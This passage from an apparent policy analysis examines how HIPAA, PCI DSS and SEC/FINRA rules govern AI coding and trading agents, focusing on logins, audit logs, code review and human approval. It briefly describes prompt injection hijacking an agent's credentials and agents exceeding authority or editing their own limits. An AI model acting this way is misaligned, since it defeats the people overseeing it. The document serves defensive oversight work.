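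Paragraph (c) still matters for the vendor. Suppose the vendor's staff configure the service to keep patient records it should delete. The billing company may share the liability if it closely controls the vendor's work, which a customer of a standard cloud service seldom does. Otherwise only the vendor is liable, unless the billing company also broke a rule. HHS penalizes each company it finds responsible.

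Section 164.308(a)(2) of the Security Rule requires the company to identify one security official, who is responsible for developing and implementing its security policies. The official doesn't sign a yearly certificate, as a chief executive must under Sarbanes-Oxley, and isn't personally responsible for every access. The company must also have a policy for sanctioning members of its workforce who break the security rules. It could discipline the engineer if she ignored a policy on what her agent was allowed to open. Without a policy on what the agent may open, the company may have nobody to discipline, and taking away the agent's login may be sensible but wouldn't deter anyone.

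### Penalties that depend on what the company should have known

The size of a penalty depends on the company's state of mind. The amounts below are the regulation's base figures, which HHS adjusts for inflation.

| State of mind | Base penalty for each violation |
|---|---|
| The company did not know, and would not have known with reasonable diligence | $100 to $50,000 |
| It knew or should have known, but without willful neglect | $1,000 to $50,000 |
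| Willful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $10,000 to $50,000 |
| Willful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | At least $50,000 |

Willful neglect means a deliberate failure to comply, or reckless indifference to the duty to comply. The regulation caps total penalties for identical violations at $1.5 million a year, again before adjustment for inflation.

HHS cannot impose a civil penalty if the company shows that the violation did not involve willful neglect and that it corrected the violation within 30 days. That period starts when the company learns of the violation or would have learned of it with reasonable diligence, so it can expire before a company that never reads its logs discovers the violation.

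This part of HIPAA would transfer well to other uses of AI agents. Sarbanes-Oxley relies on a separate duty to make officers look for flaws, whereas HIPAA's penalties provide the incentive themselves. A company gains little by staying ignorant of what its agents do and has good reason to find and fix mistakes early.

### Logs, but no second pair of eyes

Section 164.312(b) requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that hold patient data. Section 164.308(a)(1) also requires regular review of records such as audit logs and access reports. Neither specifies which fields a log must contain or how often someone must review it. A log entry that names only the engineer would arguably satisfy the duty to record, even though she opened nothing herself.

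Logging an agent's accesses under its user's name would make the logs much harder to examine. A reviewer looking for snooping usually compares each access with the person's job, so a nurse who opens the file of a patient on another ward stands out. If the log shows that an engineer opened 10,000 files overnight, the reviewer may suspect theft, but her agent may have been running a test. The reviewer can't tell which from the log, and after a few false alarms may start to ignore such entries, even when one records a real theft.

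When HHS investigates a company, the company must open its facilities, books and records during business hours, including patient data. If HHS believes that someone may hide or destroy documents, it can come at any time without notice. If HHS subpoenas the company to testify, the company must choose "one or more natural persons who will testify on its behalf", on matters "known or reasonably available" to it. A human then has to explain what the agent did, although it need not be anyone who supervised it.

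HHS can begin a penalty case up to six years after a violation. A company that deletes its agents' session logs after 90 days may by then have little evidence to offer, whether in records or witness testimony.

No provision of the Security Rule requires separation of duties. The closest requirements cover authorizing access and re-evaluating security when operations change. HIPAA therefore doesn't expressly require the reviewing agent, whose independence an auditor would examine closely under Sarbanes-Oxley. The company could have let the coding agent deploy its own work without breaking any express HIPAA rule.

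HHS could still argue from each company's duty to analyze the risks to its patient data and reduce them to a reasonable level. A company that lets an AI agent alter a live system holding patient records, and never considers what might go wrong, has probably not done that analysis properly. But separation of duties then depends on each company's own judgment of risk, which is a weak basis for a control that limits what the company finds convenient.

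### The "minimum necessary" for an agent that can read everything

Unlike the other two main regimes, the Privacy Rule limits how much patient data a company may use, disclose or request. Under section 164.502(b), the company must make reasonable efforts to keep to the minimum necessary for its purpose. Under section 164.514(d), it may not use an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it. A doctor who requests records to treat a patient is exempt, but the limit still applies to billing.

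The agent's work counts as a "use" of the files even though no human looked at them, because the regulations define "use" to include the "examination, or analysis" of information within the company that holds it, and do not require a human reader. The same task becomes a "disclosure", which means releasing information outside the company, if the agent passes a record to a model on an outside vendor's servers.

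The method for applying the limit is again written for human staff. Section 164.514(d) requires a company to identify the people or classes of people in its workforce who need access, and the categories of information each needs. A billing clerk's needs are fairly easy to identify. The clerk needs names, dates, treatment codes and amounts, but not the psychiatrist's notes.

The minimum necessary standard is harder to apply to an agent, because an agent works out what it needs as it goes. An agent told to fix part-payments may open a complete record to find out why one payment failed, then open 500 more to check for the same fault. Each step can look reasonable, but the standard measures necessity against a purpose, and a vague instruction gives the company only a vague purpose with which to justify the access.

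The company can avoid most of this by deciding beforehand what the agent can reach. The coding agent probably doesn't need real patient records to rewrite the program, since invented test records would do. The finished program needs some real data, but the company can give it a database view that contains only the payment fields. An instruction in the prompt not to read diagnoses is a much weaker safeguard than a view without a diagnosis column. If such a view is easy to build, a company that relied on the prompt would have trouble calling its efforts reasonable.

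HHS has changed the Privacy Rule for other purposes. A final rule published on November 19, 2026 takes effect on January 19, 2027, and companies must comply by July 19 (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*). It gives patients faster access to their records, within 15 days, and supports sharing data with social services (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine had expected that the rule might also exempt some disclosures involving health plans from the minimum necessary standard when they are made to coordinate patients' care. Such an exemption would not help an agent that repairs a billing program.

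### The proposed Security Rule

A revised Security Rule would do more to identify individual agents. In January 2025, HHS (2025) proposed the first changes to the rule since 2013. The proposal would clarify the definitions of "user" and "authentication" and add the term "technology asset", which includes software. Companies would have to give each technology asset an identifier, as they do for each user. An agent would then need its own identifier whether or not it counted as a person.

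Companies would also have to keep an inventory of their technology assets and map how patient data moves through their systems. HHS argued that a proper risk analysis already requires an inventory, even though the existing rule does not say so explicitly. If HHS is right, the billing company should already have a list of every agent that can reach patient records. A company without one would probably argue that the rule's text does not require it.

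The proposal covers artificial intelligence in a request for information on emerging technologies, alongside quantum computing and virtual reality. Paubox, a health email company, explains in *Where to get reliable information on AI and HIPAA* (2026) that patient data in AI training sets, prediction models and algorithms would fall within HIPAA's scope, and that the inventory would include AI software that interacts with patient data. The inventory would help a company find its agents but would not specify how closely to supervise them.

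*Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) lists the other main proposals. A company would have to audit its own compliance at least once a year and get yearly written verification that its business associates have certain technical safeguards in place. HHS would also abolish "addressable" safeguards, which a company may now replace with an alternative if it documents why.

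The proposed changes are not law, so the Security Rule as last revised in 2013 still governs. Paubox reports that more than 100 hospital and provider groups asked HHS to withdraw the proposal, citing a first-year cost that HHS itself estimated at roughly $9 billion. In 2026 the government moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a "long-term action". Davis Wright Tremaine suspects that HHS will adopt only the less controversial parts. The delay was still in effect in November, when electronic-records vendors complained in the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that some proposed requirements refer to outside standards without naming them.

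### The health sector's own rules for agents

Hospitals, insurers and vendors have written more detailed guidance through the Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC), an industry body that advises the government on threats to health care. The council's advice on agents appears in two guides from 2026.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide*, published in April 2026, tells hospitals to treat AI agents as "a new category of insider". Each agent should have a unique identity with documented limits. The hospital should manage the agent's credentials as strictly as those of a powerful service account, and record how the agent normally behaves so that it can detect unusual access. The council regards an agent with excessive access to health records as functionally equivalent to a compromised insider. The comparison is useful because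 hospitals already have procedures for suspicious insiders and can apply them without deciding whether an agent is a person.

The same guide suggests extra clauses for contracts with AI vendors. They would ban the vendor from training models on patient data without written consent, limit the AI system's access under the minimum necessary standard, and bind subcontractors to the same duties. They would also cover patient data that remains embedded in a model after the contract ends, which an ordinary promise to return or destroy files does not deal with.

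The second guide, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), is more prescriptive. It requires the audit trail to attribute each action "to both the AI system identity and the human who authorized" the system's operation. AI systems must not run under shared human accounts, and they must not be able to create new credentials or widen their own access. A company must also prevent one agent from gaining extra access by calling on another that has more.

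These rules fill the main gap in the Security Rule's text. Because the log names both the engineer and her agent, a reviewer can tell her work from the agent's and still knows which human to question. The council also wants segregation of duties for AI credentials. Its example is an agent that may look up a patient's medications but has no credentials to change orders. This limits what a single agent can do, but it doesn't require an independent reviewer for the agent's work.

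The council relies on human approval for that. A person should approve an agent's "consequential" actions, which include changing a patient's record, submitting a bill, opening records beyond the immediate clinical context, and anything hard to reverse. How strict the approval is depends on the system's risk. In critical systems, a human approves every such action. In high-risk systems, a human approves categories of actions, and the log records each one. In medium-risk systems, agents may carry out preapproved routine actions, with periodic human review.

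The guide is somewhat inconsistent about billing. It lists billing submissions among the actions that should need approval "at minimum", but a company that rates its billing agent as medium risk could let it submit routine bills without approval. The result depends heavily on who assigns the rating, because the company has an obvious interest in a low one.

The council also wants companies to be able to stop an agent partway through a task, hold its pending actions for a human to review, and test this at least once a year. Companies need this because an agent can change many records before anyone notices. In a hospital, stopping an agent halfway can itself be dangerous, so the council adds that the procedure must not harm patients.

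HHS cannot fine anyone for ignoring these guides. The council states that using them is voluntary and does not guarantee compliance with the law. A "must" in the guides binds a company only if the company adopts it as an internal rule.

### One night's test on 10,000 records

Suppose the billing company's coding agent opens 10,000 complete patient files in one night while testing its change. It uses the engineer's login and sends the text to a model on an outside vendor's servers. No human reads any of the files. A patient later complains, and HHS investigates.

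The company used and disclosed the records, so it cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted alone. It would struggle to justify opening complete files to test a change to part-payments. HHS would also ask for its contract with the vendor. Without one, the company had no right to send the records, however carefully the vendor protected them.

The company then has to decide whether this was a breach that it must report to the hospitals. Under Section 164.402, the access is presumed to be a breach unless the company can show a low probability that the data was compromised. An exception covers unintentional access, in good faith and within the scope of authority, by "a workforce member or person acting under the authority" of the company, but the agent is neither. The company could argue that the engineer was the one who accessed the data, and that she acted in good faith, but this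 argument would depend on her having had the authority to open 10,000 complete files.

The company would probably respond to a proposed penalty by saying that it did not know about the violations. HHS could reply that 10,000 files opened in one night under one name would have been obvious to anyone who read the log, which would support a penalty from the second row of the table. If HHS counted each file as a violation, the base minimum of $1,000 per violation would total $10 million, but the yearly cap for identical violations would reduce that to $1.5 million. If the security official had ignored warnings about the agent, HHS could allege willful neglect.

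The company would be in a much better position if a reviewer had spotted the activity the next morning. It could have cut off the agent's access, had the vendor delete the records, and fixed the permissions within 30 days. If HHS accepted that as a full correction and found no willful neglect, it could not impose a civil penalty. Better still, the company could have given the agent its own login and invented patient records, so that it had no real files to open.

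## PCI DSS: an AI system cannot accept responsibility

PCI DSS expressly requires that last precaution for card data. Under Requirement 6.5.5, a company may not use live card numbers in a test system unless it protects that system as fully as the real one. If the billing company's agent had tested its change on 10,000 real card records, an assessor would mainly need to know where the test ran.

The rules on approvals and logins are just as specific. PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), from the council that the card networks founded, runs to more than 370 pages. It sets out how an assessor should test each requirement and usually states the requirement's objective. The current version, 4.0.1, dates from June 2024. The Council took comments on it from June 3 to July 20, 2026, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*.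 Tevora's *Preparing for PCI DSS v5.0*, a consultancy guide, treats a successor as something still to plan for.

The standard covers any software that could affect the security of card data, even if it never handles a card number. To test change control, an assessor picks recent changes to live systems and traces each one to its paperwork. Suppose the assessor picks the October change to part-payments, which the coding agent wrote and deployed and only the reviewing agent checked.

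### Can one agent review another's code?

Under Requirement 6.2.3, a company must review its custom software for vulnerabilities before release. The review may be manual, automated or both. Requirement 6.2.3.1 adds conditions for manual reviews only. The reviewer must be an individual who knows about secure coding and did not write the code. Management must also approve the code before release. "Management" can be anyone with formal accountability for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code.

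This wording works well if automated review only scans for known flaws and a person does whatever needs judgment. The reviewing agent is software, but it reads and comments on code much as a colleague would. An assessor could classify its work in three ways.

| The agent's review counts as | What the company must then show | The October change |
|---|---|---|
| A manual review by another individual | An independent and knowledgeable reviewer, plus a manager's approval | Fails, because no manager approved it |
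| An automated review | A check against secure coding rules and for existing and emerging vulnerabilities, with corrections before release | May pass |
| Neither | A separate review by a scanner or a human | Fails, unless the company also ran one |

The most natural reading is that the agent's review is automated. An assessor is unlikely to accept an agent as an "individual", since the Council's guidance on AI notes that AI systems are not human individuals. The company would gain nothing from that reading anyway, because it would still need the manager. The case for "neither" is based on the idea that automated tools should give the same findings on the same code, a condition the requirement does not contain.

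Under that reading, the requirement calls for independence, expertise and a manager's approval when a human reviews the code, but for none of them when an agent does. The coding agent could even review its own work. The lack of an independence rule hardly mattered for scanners, which apply the same rules whoever wrote the code, but an agent may overlook the same flaws in review that it missed when writing the code.

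PCI DSS version 4.0.1 requires a reviewer other than the code's author only for manual reviews. SecurityMetrics' *Code Reviews*, advice from a payment-security firm, describes the rule as covering automatic reviews too, which would close this gap. However, it cites Requirement 6.3.2, which in version 4.0.1 deals with software inventories.

There are good reasons to let agents review code. According to the standard's guidance, code review is tiring and works best in small amounts, but an agent can read every change with the same thoroughness. The billing company could have the agent review every change and a human also review those that affect card data or the ledger. It could also plant known flaws in test code and count how many the agent finds, which would give the assessor better evidence than a log of approvals.

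Requirement 6.2.2 is similarly outdated. It requires yearly security training for "personnel" who develop custom software, so a coding agent has no training requirement to meet, even when it writes the whole change.

### Approval and separated roles

Even if the automated review passes, the company still needs someone to approve the change. Requirement 6.5.1 calls for a written reason for the change, an assessment of its security impact, tests, a way to reverse it, and documented approval by "authorized parties". According to the accompanying advice, the approvers should be individuals with the authority and knowledge to understand the impact.

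The assessor would probably record a failure here, even after accepting the code review. The billing company could argue that the reviewing agent is an authorized party because its login allows it to approve changes. But as under Sarbanes-Oxley, a login alone does not confer authority, and according to the Council's principles for AI, an AI system should not grant management-level approvals.

Requirement 6.5.4 also calls for separate roles for work on test systems and work on live ones, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. PCI SSC describes this as separation of duties. The coding agent both wrote and deployed the change, so the company had no such separation.

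On small teams, one person may hold several roles if extra procedures keep that person accountable. The standard's example is a developer who uses separate accounts for development and live systems. Giving an agent two logins in the same way would add little if the agent could switch freely between them.

A better arrangement is fairly easy to set up. The company can remove the coding agent's permission to deploy and make the release system accept only changes with a human's recorded approval. That human should not be the engineer who configured both agents, because the standard's advice on access suggests having different people handle configuration and approve changes.

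### Service accounts and the engineer's login

PCI DSS is clearer than HIPAA about programs needing identities. The introduction to Requirement 8 describes unique identification for "each person or process", and the section covers service accounts unless a rule excludes them. But several rules treat people's accounts and service accounts differently.

| Subject | A person's account | A service account |
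|---|---|---|
| Privileges (7.2.2, 7.2.5) | The least the job needs | The least the program needs to operate |
| Access review (7.2.4, 7.2.5.1) | At least every six months | At an interval the company sets by risk analysis |
| Direct queries of stored card data (7.2.6) | Only for the responsible administrators | No specific ban, only the general limit on privileges |
| Use by several people (8.2.2, 8.6.1) | Only in exceptional circumstances | People may log in only in exceptional circumstances |

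An agent with a service account gets the looser rule in two of these rows, and the rule on direct queries is the more worrying of the two. An engineer who is not an administrator must go through an application that limits which queries she can run on the card database. The rule for service accounts has no such limit, presumably because a conventional program sends only the queries its developers wrote. An agent writes its own queries as it works, so a careful company would apply the stricter rule to it.

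The least privilege an agent needs changes with the task, so it is as hard to work out as the minimum necessary under HIPAA. The standard suggests limiting a service account to certain hours and certain computers. The billing company could go further and grant the coding agent access for one task at a time.

Delegated access creates a logging problem because the agent's actions are recorded in the engineer's name. The objective of Requirement 8.2.1 is that "All actions by all users are attributable to an individual." Such an entry formally meets this objective, even if the agent acted while the engineer was asleep. An assessor might call the arrangement a shared login, which Requirement 8.2.2 allows only as an exception.

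The standard's advice on idle sessions lets a user log in, start a program and lock the computer while the program runs, and the company could reasonably answer that the engineer did just that. But the advice suits a program whose work she chose when she started it, such as an overnight report. If the agent decides during the night which card records to open, the assessor can no longer tell from her login what she decided.

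Requirement 8.6 covers the opposite case, in which a person logs in to a program's account. Management must approve this, and the company must be able to attribute every action to an individual. The rule would apply to an engineer who borrowed the agent's login, but it doesn't restrict the agent. If people can log in to an account, the company must also keep its password out of scripts and source code. This old rule has become more useful because coding agents routinely read both.

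Unlike HIPAA, PCI DSS lists what a log must record about each event. Requirement 10.2 requires the user's identity, the type of event, the time, whether the event succeeded, where it came from, and the data or system affected. The assessor could use these fields to establish which account changed the billing program and when, but none of them records the instruction behind the change. If the company kept only the required fields, nobody could tell from the log whether the engineer had asked for the new ledger dates.

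### What the Council wants humans to keep

The Council's principles for AI deal with agents directly. Jamieson presented them in *AI Principles* (2025) on the Council's blog on September 11, 2025. They list what must, should not, should and may be done with AI. The only "must" is that a company deploy and manage AI in compliance with the Council's standards, however hard the system is to understand. Everything else is guidance, so an assessor can fail a company for ignoring it only if the company has also broken the standard.

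The PCI Security Standards Council says AI systems "cannot accept or take on responsibility", and that companies should not give them work that requires someone to formally accept responsibility. Its examples are management approval and key custody (looking after the cryptographic keys that protect card data).

Under the PCAOB's auditing standard, the person performing a control needs authority and competence, and a good enough agent might one day be said to have both. The Council also requires someone who can accept responsibility, a condition that better models will not meet. Even if the reviewing agent caught every flaw, it could not sign the release. The principle is a good candidate for wider AI governance because regulators would not have to revise it each time the models improved.

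But companies can get around the principle by automating a step that would otherwise need a person's approval. The Council does not define formal acceptance, and 6.2.3.1 requires a manager's approval only for manual code reviews. If a company automates the review, neither a human nor an AI accepts responsibility for it. The principle still has some effect because 6.5.1 requires a separate approval.

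The Council also wants companies to log what an AI system does and to hold one person responsible for it, however large the team. Where possible, the logs should include the prompts and the system's reasoning, which would supply what Requirement 10.2 leaves out. The responsible person resembles the named owner in COSO's guidance, but COSO's owner can change the tool, and the Council's principles do not mention any such power. A company could name a junior engineer who has no way to stop the agent, and naming that person would mainly help assign blame.

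The individual also faces no penalty under PCI DSS, which the banks enforce against companies, so any consequences have to come from the employer. This is a much weaker form of personal responsibility than a chief executive's certification under Sarbanes-Oxley, but it falls on someone closer to the agent.

The Council accepts that AI may write, test and deploy code, but it wants a human to oversee the whole process. The engineer started the coding agent but did nothing after giving the instruction, so it would be a poor reading of "oversight" if the billing company named her as the overseer.

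Several other principles would have changed how the company set up its agents. Each AI system should have its own credentials, which the company can track and revoke, so the coding agent should not have worked under the engineer's login. Staff should be able to switch the system off easily. They should keep passwords, keys and unprotected card data away from it, and continue to check its work after deployment because its behavior can drift. When they rehearse a security incident, they should consider the agent as a possible "malicious insider", a comparison the health sector's council also makes.

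### One signature for 2,000 changes

The principles are less strict about approval for software patches. An AI system may help decide which patches a network needs and then install them. A responsible human should authorize this, but if a risk analysis supports it, that person can give blanket approval instead of approving each system separately.

Patches are a favorable example because the software's maker has written and usually tested them, and other customers are installing them too. A manager who approves security patches for 400 servers every Sunday night knows roughly what will happen, and the most likely harm is that some servers stop working.

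A manager who approves "any change the coding agent makes to the billing program" knows far less. If the agent deploys 40 changes a week, one signature in January covers about 2,000 changes by the end of December, including the October change that misdated revenue. In effect, the manager has approved the agent rather than any of its changes. For custom code, a blanket approval this wide makes the principle of human approval meaningless.

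Requirement 6.5.1 somewhat limits the damage a blanket approval can do. The blanket approval may count as the documented approval for each change, but each change still needs its own reason, impact assessment and tests. The coding agent can write all of these, however, so the assessor could find complete paperwork for 2,000 changes that no human had read.

The Council returned to this in October 2026 with *Security Considerations for AI Systems*. Malone's *Just Published* describes it as an information supplement, a type of document that cannot replace or extend the standard. IT Business Net's *PCI SSC Publishes Additional Guidance on Securing AI in Payment Environments* (2026) confirms that it is not mandatory. Pogorelec's *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (2026) reports that the supplement describes two ways to supervise an AI system. In one, a human approves each task.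 In the other, the system carries out authorized actions under monitoring, and the company defines in advance which actions it may take, which ones need approval, what triggers a shutdown and how to reverse a change.

The supplement is stricter about agents that can read unencrypted card data, calling for explicit human approval of any action involving that data. It also recommends that a suitable person formally accept responsibility for an AI system's output, and that controls outside the system, such as network isolation, limit its access. Companies should avoid combining sensitive data, a way to communicate externally and unrestricted input from untrusted sources in one system. If a job needs all three, Pogorelec reports, the Council recommends splitting it among agents with different permissions. Companies have traditionally separated duties to limit what one dishonest employee can do.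 Here, the separation limits what an attacker can achieve by slipping instructions to one agent.

A standing approval should also expire. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, proposes that security teams keep a table of what their AI agents may do. Each row covers one workflow and records the level of autonomy, who is responsible for it, and when the permission expires. An expiry date would make the billing company review its agents even if nothing had visibly gone wrong.

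Blanket approval is defensible if the approver can describe the worst change it allows and the company can undo that change quickly. The billing company could reasonably approve all changes to the wording of its invoices in advance, but a human would need to approve each change to how the program dates revenue or reads card records. That is practical if such changes make up five of the week's 40. Experiments have begun to test whether the human would read them properly.

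The PCI Security Standards Council makes another exception for emergencies. An AI system may respond to an attack without prior approval if its action is "fail-secure", such as isolating a machine or slowing network traffic. Waiting for a human could do more harm than a false alarm. But the Council warns that this might make denial-of-service attacks easier. An attacker who learned what triggers the agent's response could use it to cut off the billing system and stop all payments. The action would still protect the card data, so whether it counts as safe depends on what the company most needs to protect.

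### AI in the assessor's hands

The Council had earlier applied the same reasoning to assessors, the people who check compliance. It announced its guidelines for them on March 17, 2025 (Malone, 2025, *New Guidance*). *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (PCI SSC, 2025) lets assessors use AI to review documents, prepare work papers, conduct remote interviews and write reports. But PCI SSC explains in its summary that AI is "a tool, not an assessor", and that human assessors remain responsible for every finding and final decision. Assessors must also tell clients about their use of AI and get consent. According to Wolf & Company's *What the PCI Security Standards Council's AI Guidance Means for Assessors*, this requirement covers even ordinary tools such as transcription software.

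The rule matters more when the client uses AI too. An agent at the billing company might summarize the security logs, and the assessor's AI tool might then read the summaries. The Council's principles describe the worst case as an AI system that keeps reporting that everything is fine when it isn't. An assessor who is personally responsible for the findings has a good reason to check some of the original logs.

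### Is the standard silent on agents?

None of this advice is part of the standard, which does not mention AI. In *PCI DSS and the AI Agent Era*, Revilla, who founded the payment-software project jPOS, considers this omission a serious gap. Revilla argues that Requirements 7 and 8 assume human users and service accounts, and that an agent is neither. It starts actions across several systems, adapts to the responses, and can be manipulated through what it reads.

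Revilla's main example is an agent on an engineer's laptop. It begins as a convenience and gradually gains her keys, her connection to the internal network and her stored passwords. Someone then hides instructions in a message or task description that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent uses her access to carry them out. Revilla recommends giving the agent a dedicated machine and separate accounts, and logging every tool it calls. Revilla also recommends that a human confirm every action that changes live data, because even a trustworthy agent reads untrustworthy inputs.

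Requiring confirmation of every change is stricter than anything in the Council's principles. It would rule out blanket approval, even for Sunday-night patches. An agent that makes many changes might also send so many requests that people stop reading them.

In *AI in Payment Environments*, Munera, a former PCI assessor, gives a more favorable account of the standard, arguing that an AI system with access to card data is in practice "another identity" and that the existing rules already apply to it. An AI system with broad database access under a generic shared login is already an audit finding, and so is unreviewed code, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Munera concedes that the standard lacks clear guidance on which AI systems are in scope and omits prompt injection and model poisoning.

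Munera is right about most of what went wrong at the billing company. The assessor can object to the missing approval and the combined roles even if the standard never mentions AI. Revilla's criticism is stronger where the rules depend on how the agent is classified, as with code review and database queries, because the company can choose the classification whose requirements are easier to meet.

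Munera suggests one way to handle such cases, the standard's "customized approach", which lets a company replace a prescribed control with one of its own that meets the stated objective. For manual code review, the objective is a process that nobody can bypass and that finds vulnerabilities effectively. The billing company could propose that its reviewing agent check every change and that a release system block anything unreviewed. It would then have to prove that the agent finds vulnerabilities, perhaps with the planted flaws described above.

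The customized approach rightly requires the company to produce evidence about its own agent and the assessor to design tests for that particular control. But Munera expects most organizations to stay with the prescribed controls because of the paperwork, and companies that only fill in a self-assessment cannot use the customized approach. Some objectives are also nearly impossible to prove. For example, the general objective for code review is that attackers cannot exploit the software through coding vulnerabilities, which no reviewer, human or otherwise, can guarantee.

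### What the AI vendor has to accept

The billing company probably rents the model behind its agents. Under the standard, a company that outsources payment work remains responsible for making sure the provider protects the card data. Requirement 12.8 obliges the company to list its service providers, check them before hiring them, get their responsibilities in writing and review their compliance every year. The company must also record which requirements each provider handles, which the company handles and which they share. Under Requirement 12.9, the provider must in turn acknowledge its responsibility in writing and give customers the information they need.

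Revilla argues that whoever runs the model is a service provider because they receive the prompts. That is clearly right if the prompts contain card numbers. It may be right even if they don't, since Requirement 12.8 also covers providers that could affect the security of card data, and a model that writes payment software could affect it. HIPAA's vendor rules are narrower, so a company that keeps all real records away from the model might fall outside them but still have to list the vendor under PCI DSS.

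The billing company is a service provider to the hospitals if it handles their card payments. A hospital can ask which requirements the billing company meets, and the billing company needs information from its AI vendor to answer fully. The vendor can reasonably accept responsibility for securing its own servers, but is unlikely to accept it for a change to part-payments that it never saw.

Responsibility for model updates is harder to assign, because perhaps neither company has agreed to check whether the reviewing agent has started to miss flaws. The record of shared duties should state who retests the agent after an update. If it doesn't, the billing company should assume that it is responsible for retesting.

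## Financial-market rules: a named person behind each trading algorithm

Securities regulators had to assign responsibility for other people's software well before companies had AI agents. By 2010, many US brokers let hedge funds and other customers send orders to stock exchanges under the broker's own market identifier, the code that identifies whose order it is. Some of these orders went straight from the customer's software to the exchange, so the broker could not stop them and might not even know about them.

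The arrangement resembles the coding agent's delegated access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that the broker was already legally responsible for all trading under its identifier. The new Rule 15c3-5 also required the broker to control that trading.

### Limits checked before each order

Trading software could by then send more than 1,000 orders a second. In the SEC's example, a malfunctioning program repeatedly places orders for 300 shares at $20 a share. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. No manager can approve orders at that speed, and reviewing the log the next morning would be too late to stop them.

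The SEC therefore required automatic checks before an order reaches the market. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker's controls to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because the price or size is out of range or because they duplicate earlier orders.

Suppose a broker limits a program to $10,000 for a single order and $5 million in total. Each order in the SEC's example is worth $6,000, so all of them pass the first limit. After 833 orders, which take less than a second, the total is $4,998,000, and the broker's system rejects the rest because one more would exceed the second limit.

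A broker can apply the check without knowing why the program sent the orders, whether it is a faulty script or an AI agent that has misread the news. This makes the check far easier to use than the PCAOB's test of whether whoever performs a control is competent. But an agent that buys unsuitable shares at $6,000 a time may never reach any of the limits, so the rule also requires that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades.

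These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may let a customer run some of the regulatory checks if that customer is itself a registered broker, but the original broker remains responsible for those checks and can't hand over the financial limits. The same principle would help the billing company. If its coding agent can edit the release system's settings, the agent can change the limits on its own releases, like a customer who sets its own credit limit.

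Each year the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, this one isn't qualified by what the executive knows, so not knowing that a limit was missing is a weaker excuse. However, the controls need only be "reasonably designed", and one failure doesn't prove that they weren't. The rule was already in force in 2012, when faulty software cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million.

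In June 2026, the SEC proposed repealing several other trading rules. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026), mentions conforming amendments to Rule 15c3-5, which refers to one of the rules that would be repealed. Rule 15c3-5's limits on orders don't depend on that reference.

### FINRA's register of algorithm designers

Rule 15c3-5 names nobody below the chief executive. To reach the people who build the software, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that supervises US brokers under the SEC's oversight, proposed a registration requirement. Under the proposal, employees would have to register as securities traders if they were "primarily responsible for the design, development or significant modification" of an algorithmic trading strategy, or if they supervised or directed that work day to day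 (FINRA, 2016). The SEC approved the change in April 2016, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Peeks Behind the Trading Algorithms Curtain* (2016). Unlike the person a company names under the PCI Council's principles, registered traders must pass an exam, and FINRA can fine them or bar them from the industry.

Mondaq's *FINRA to Expand Registration Requirements for Developers of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* explains that FINRA wanted each firm to have at least one person who knows and answers for both the trading strategy and its technical implementation. Otherwise a trader might understand the strategy and a programmer the code, with nobody responsible for making sure the two match. According to ThinkAdvisor, the underlying idea is that humans conceive and build all algorithms, and that those humans should be qualified and easy to identify.

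An AI agent doesn't fit that assumption well. Suppose a broker connects a rented model to its trading system and tells it to look for underpriced shares. The model's developers never considered this strategy, and FINRA can't register them because they don't work for a broker. The employee who wrote the instruction is arguably the designer, but a two-line prompt leaves the agent to work out most of the strategy. If the agent also rewrites its own trading code, it may make a significant modification every day that no human wrote.

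Someone at the broker must still supervise the agent day to day, and that person must register. The supervisor is therefore accountable, but may lack the knowledge of strategy and code that FINRA was looking for.

### What FINRA has told firms about agents

FINRA applies its existing rules to AI agents. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes those rules as technologically neutral, so a firm must supervise an agent as it would any other tool. FINRA warns that agents may exceed what the user intended or authorized, and that long chains of steps can make their results hard to trace. It suggests storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version the firm used and when. It also suggests that firms consider where to require human oversight and how to restrict what an agent can do, but leaves those decisions to them.

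A month later, Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, described the agents that brokers were starting to explore in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. They include agents that write and test software, and agents that form trading strategies and execute them with varying amounts of human oversight. Ruppert observes that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the predictability that ordinary supervision relies on. The post creates no new requirements, and InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) describes it as an invitation for firms to share their approaches.

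FINRA's latest report, published on December 7, 2026, is more specific. Its suggested safeguards include narrow access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or account changes. A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026).

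That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with the trade-execution agents on Ruppert's list. A firm could follow the suggestion by letting an agent propose trades that a human or a separate program then sends. Because the safeguards are suggestions, a firm may still connect an agent to its trading system, but an examiner would probably ask why the firm thought its supervision was adequate.

Customers have meanwhile begun to bring their own agents. Robinhood (2026), a retail broker, opened its service to them on May 27. The agent trades from a separate account and can reach only the money the customer deposits there, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). This limit is fixed and easy to understand. If the account holds $2,000 and the agent can't borrow, it can lose at most $2,000.

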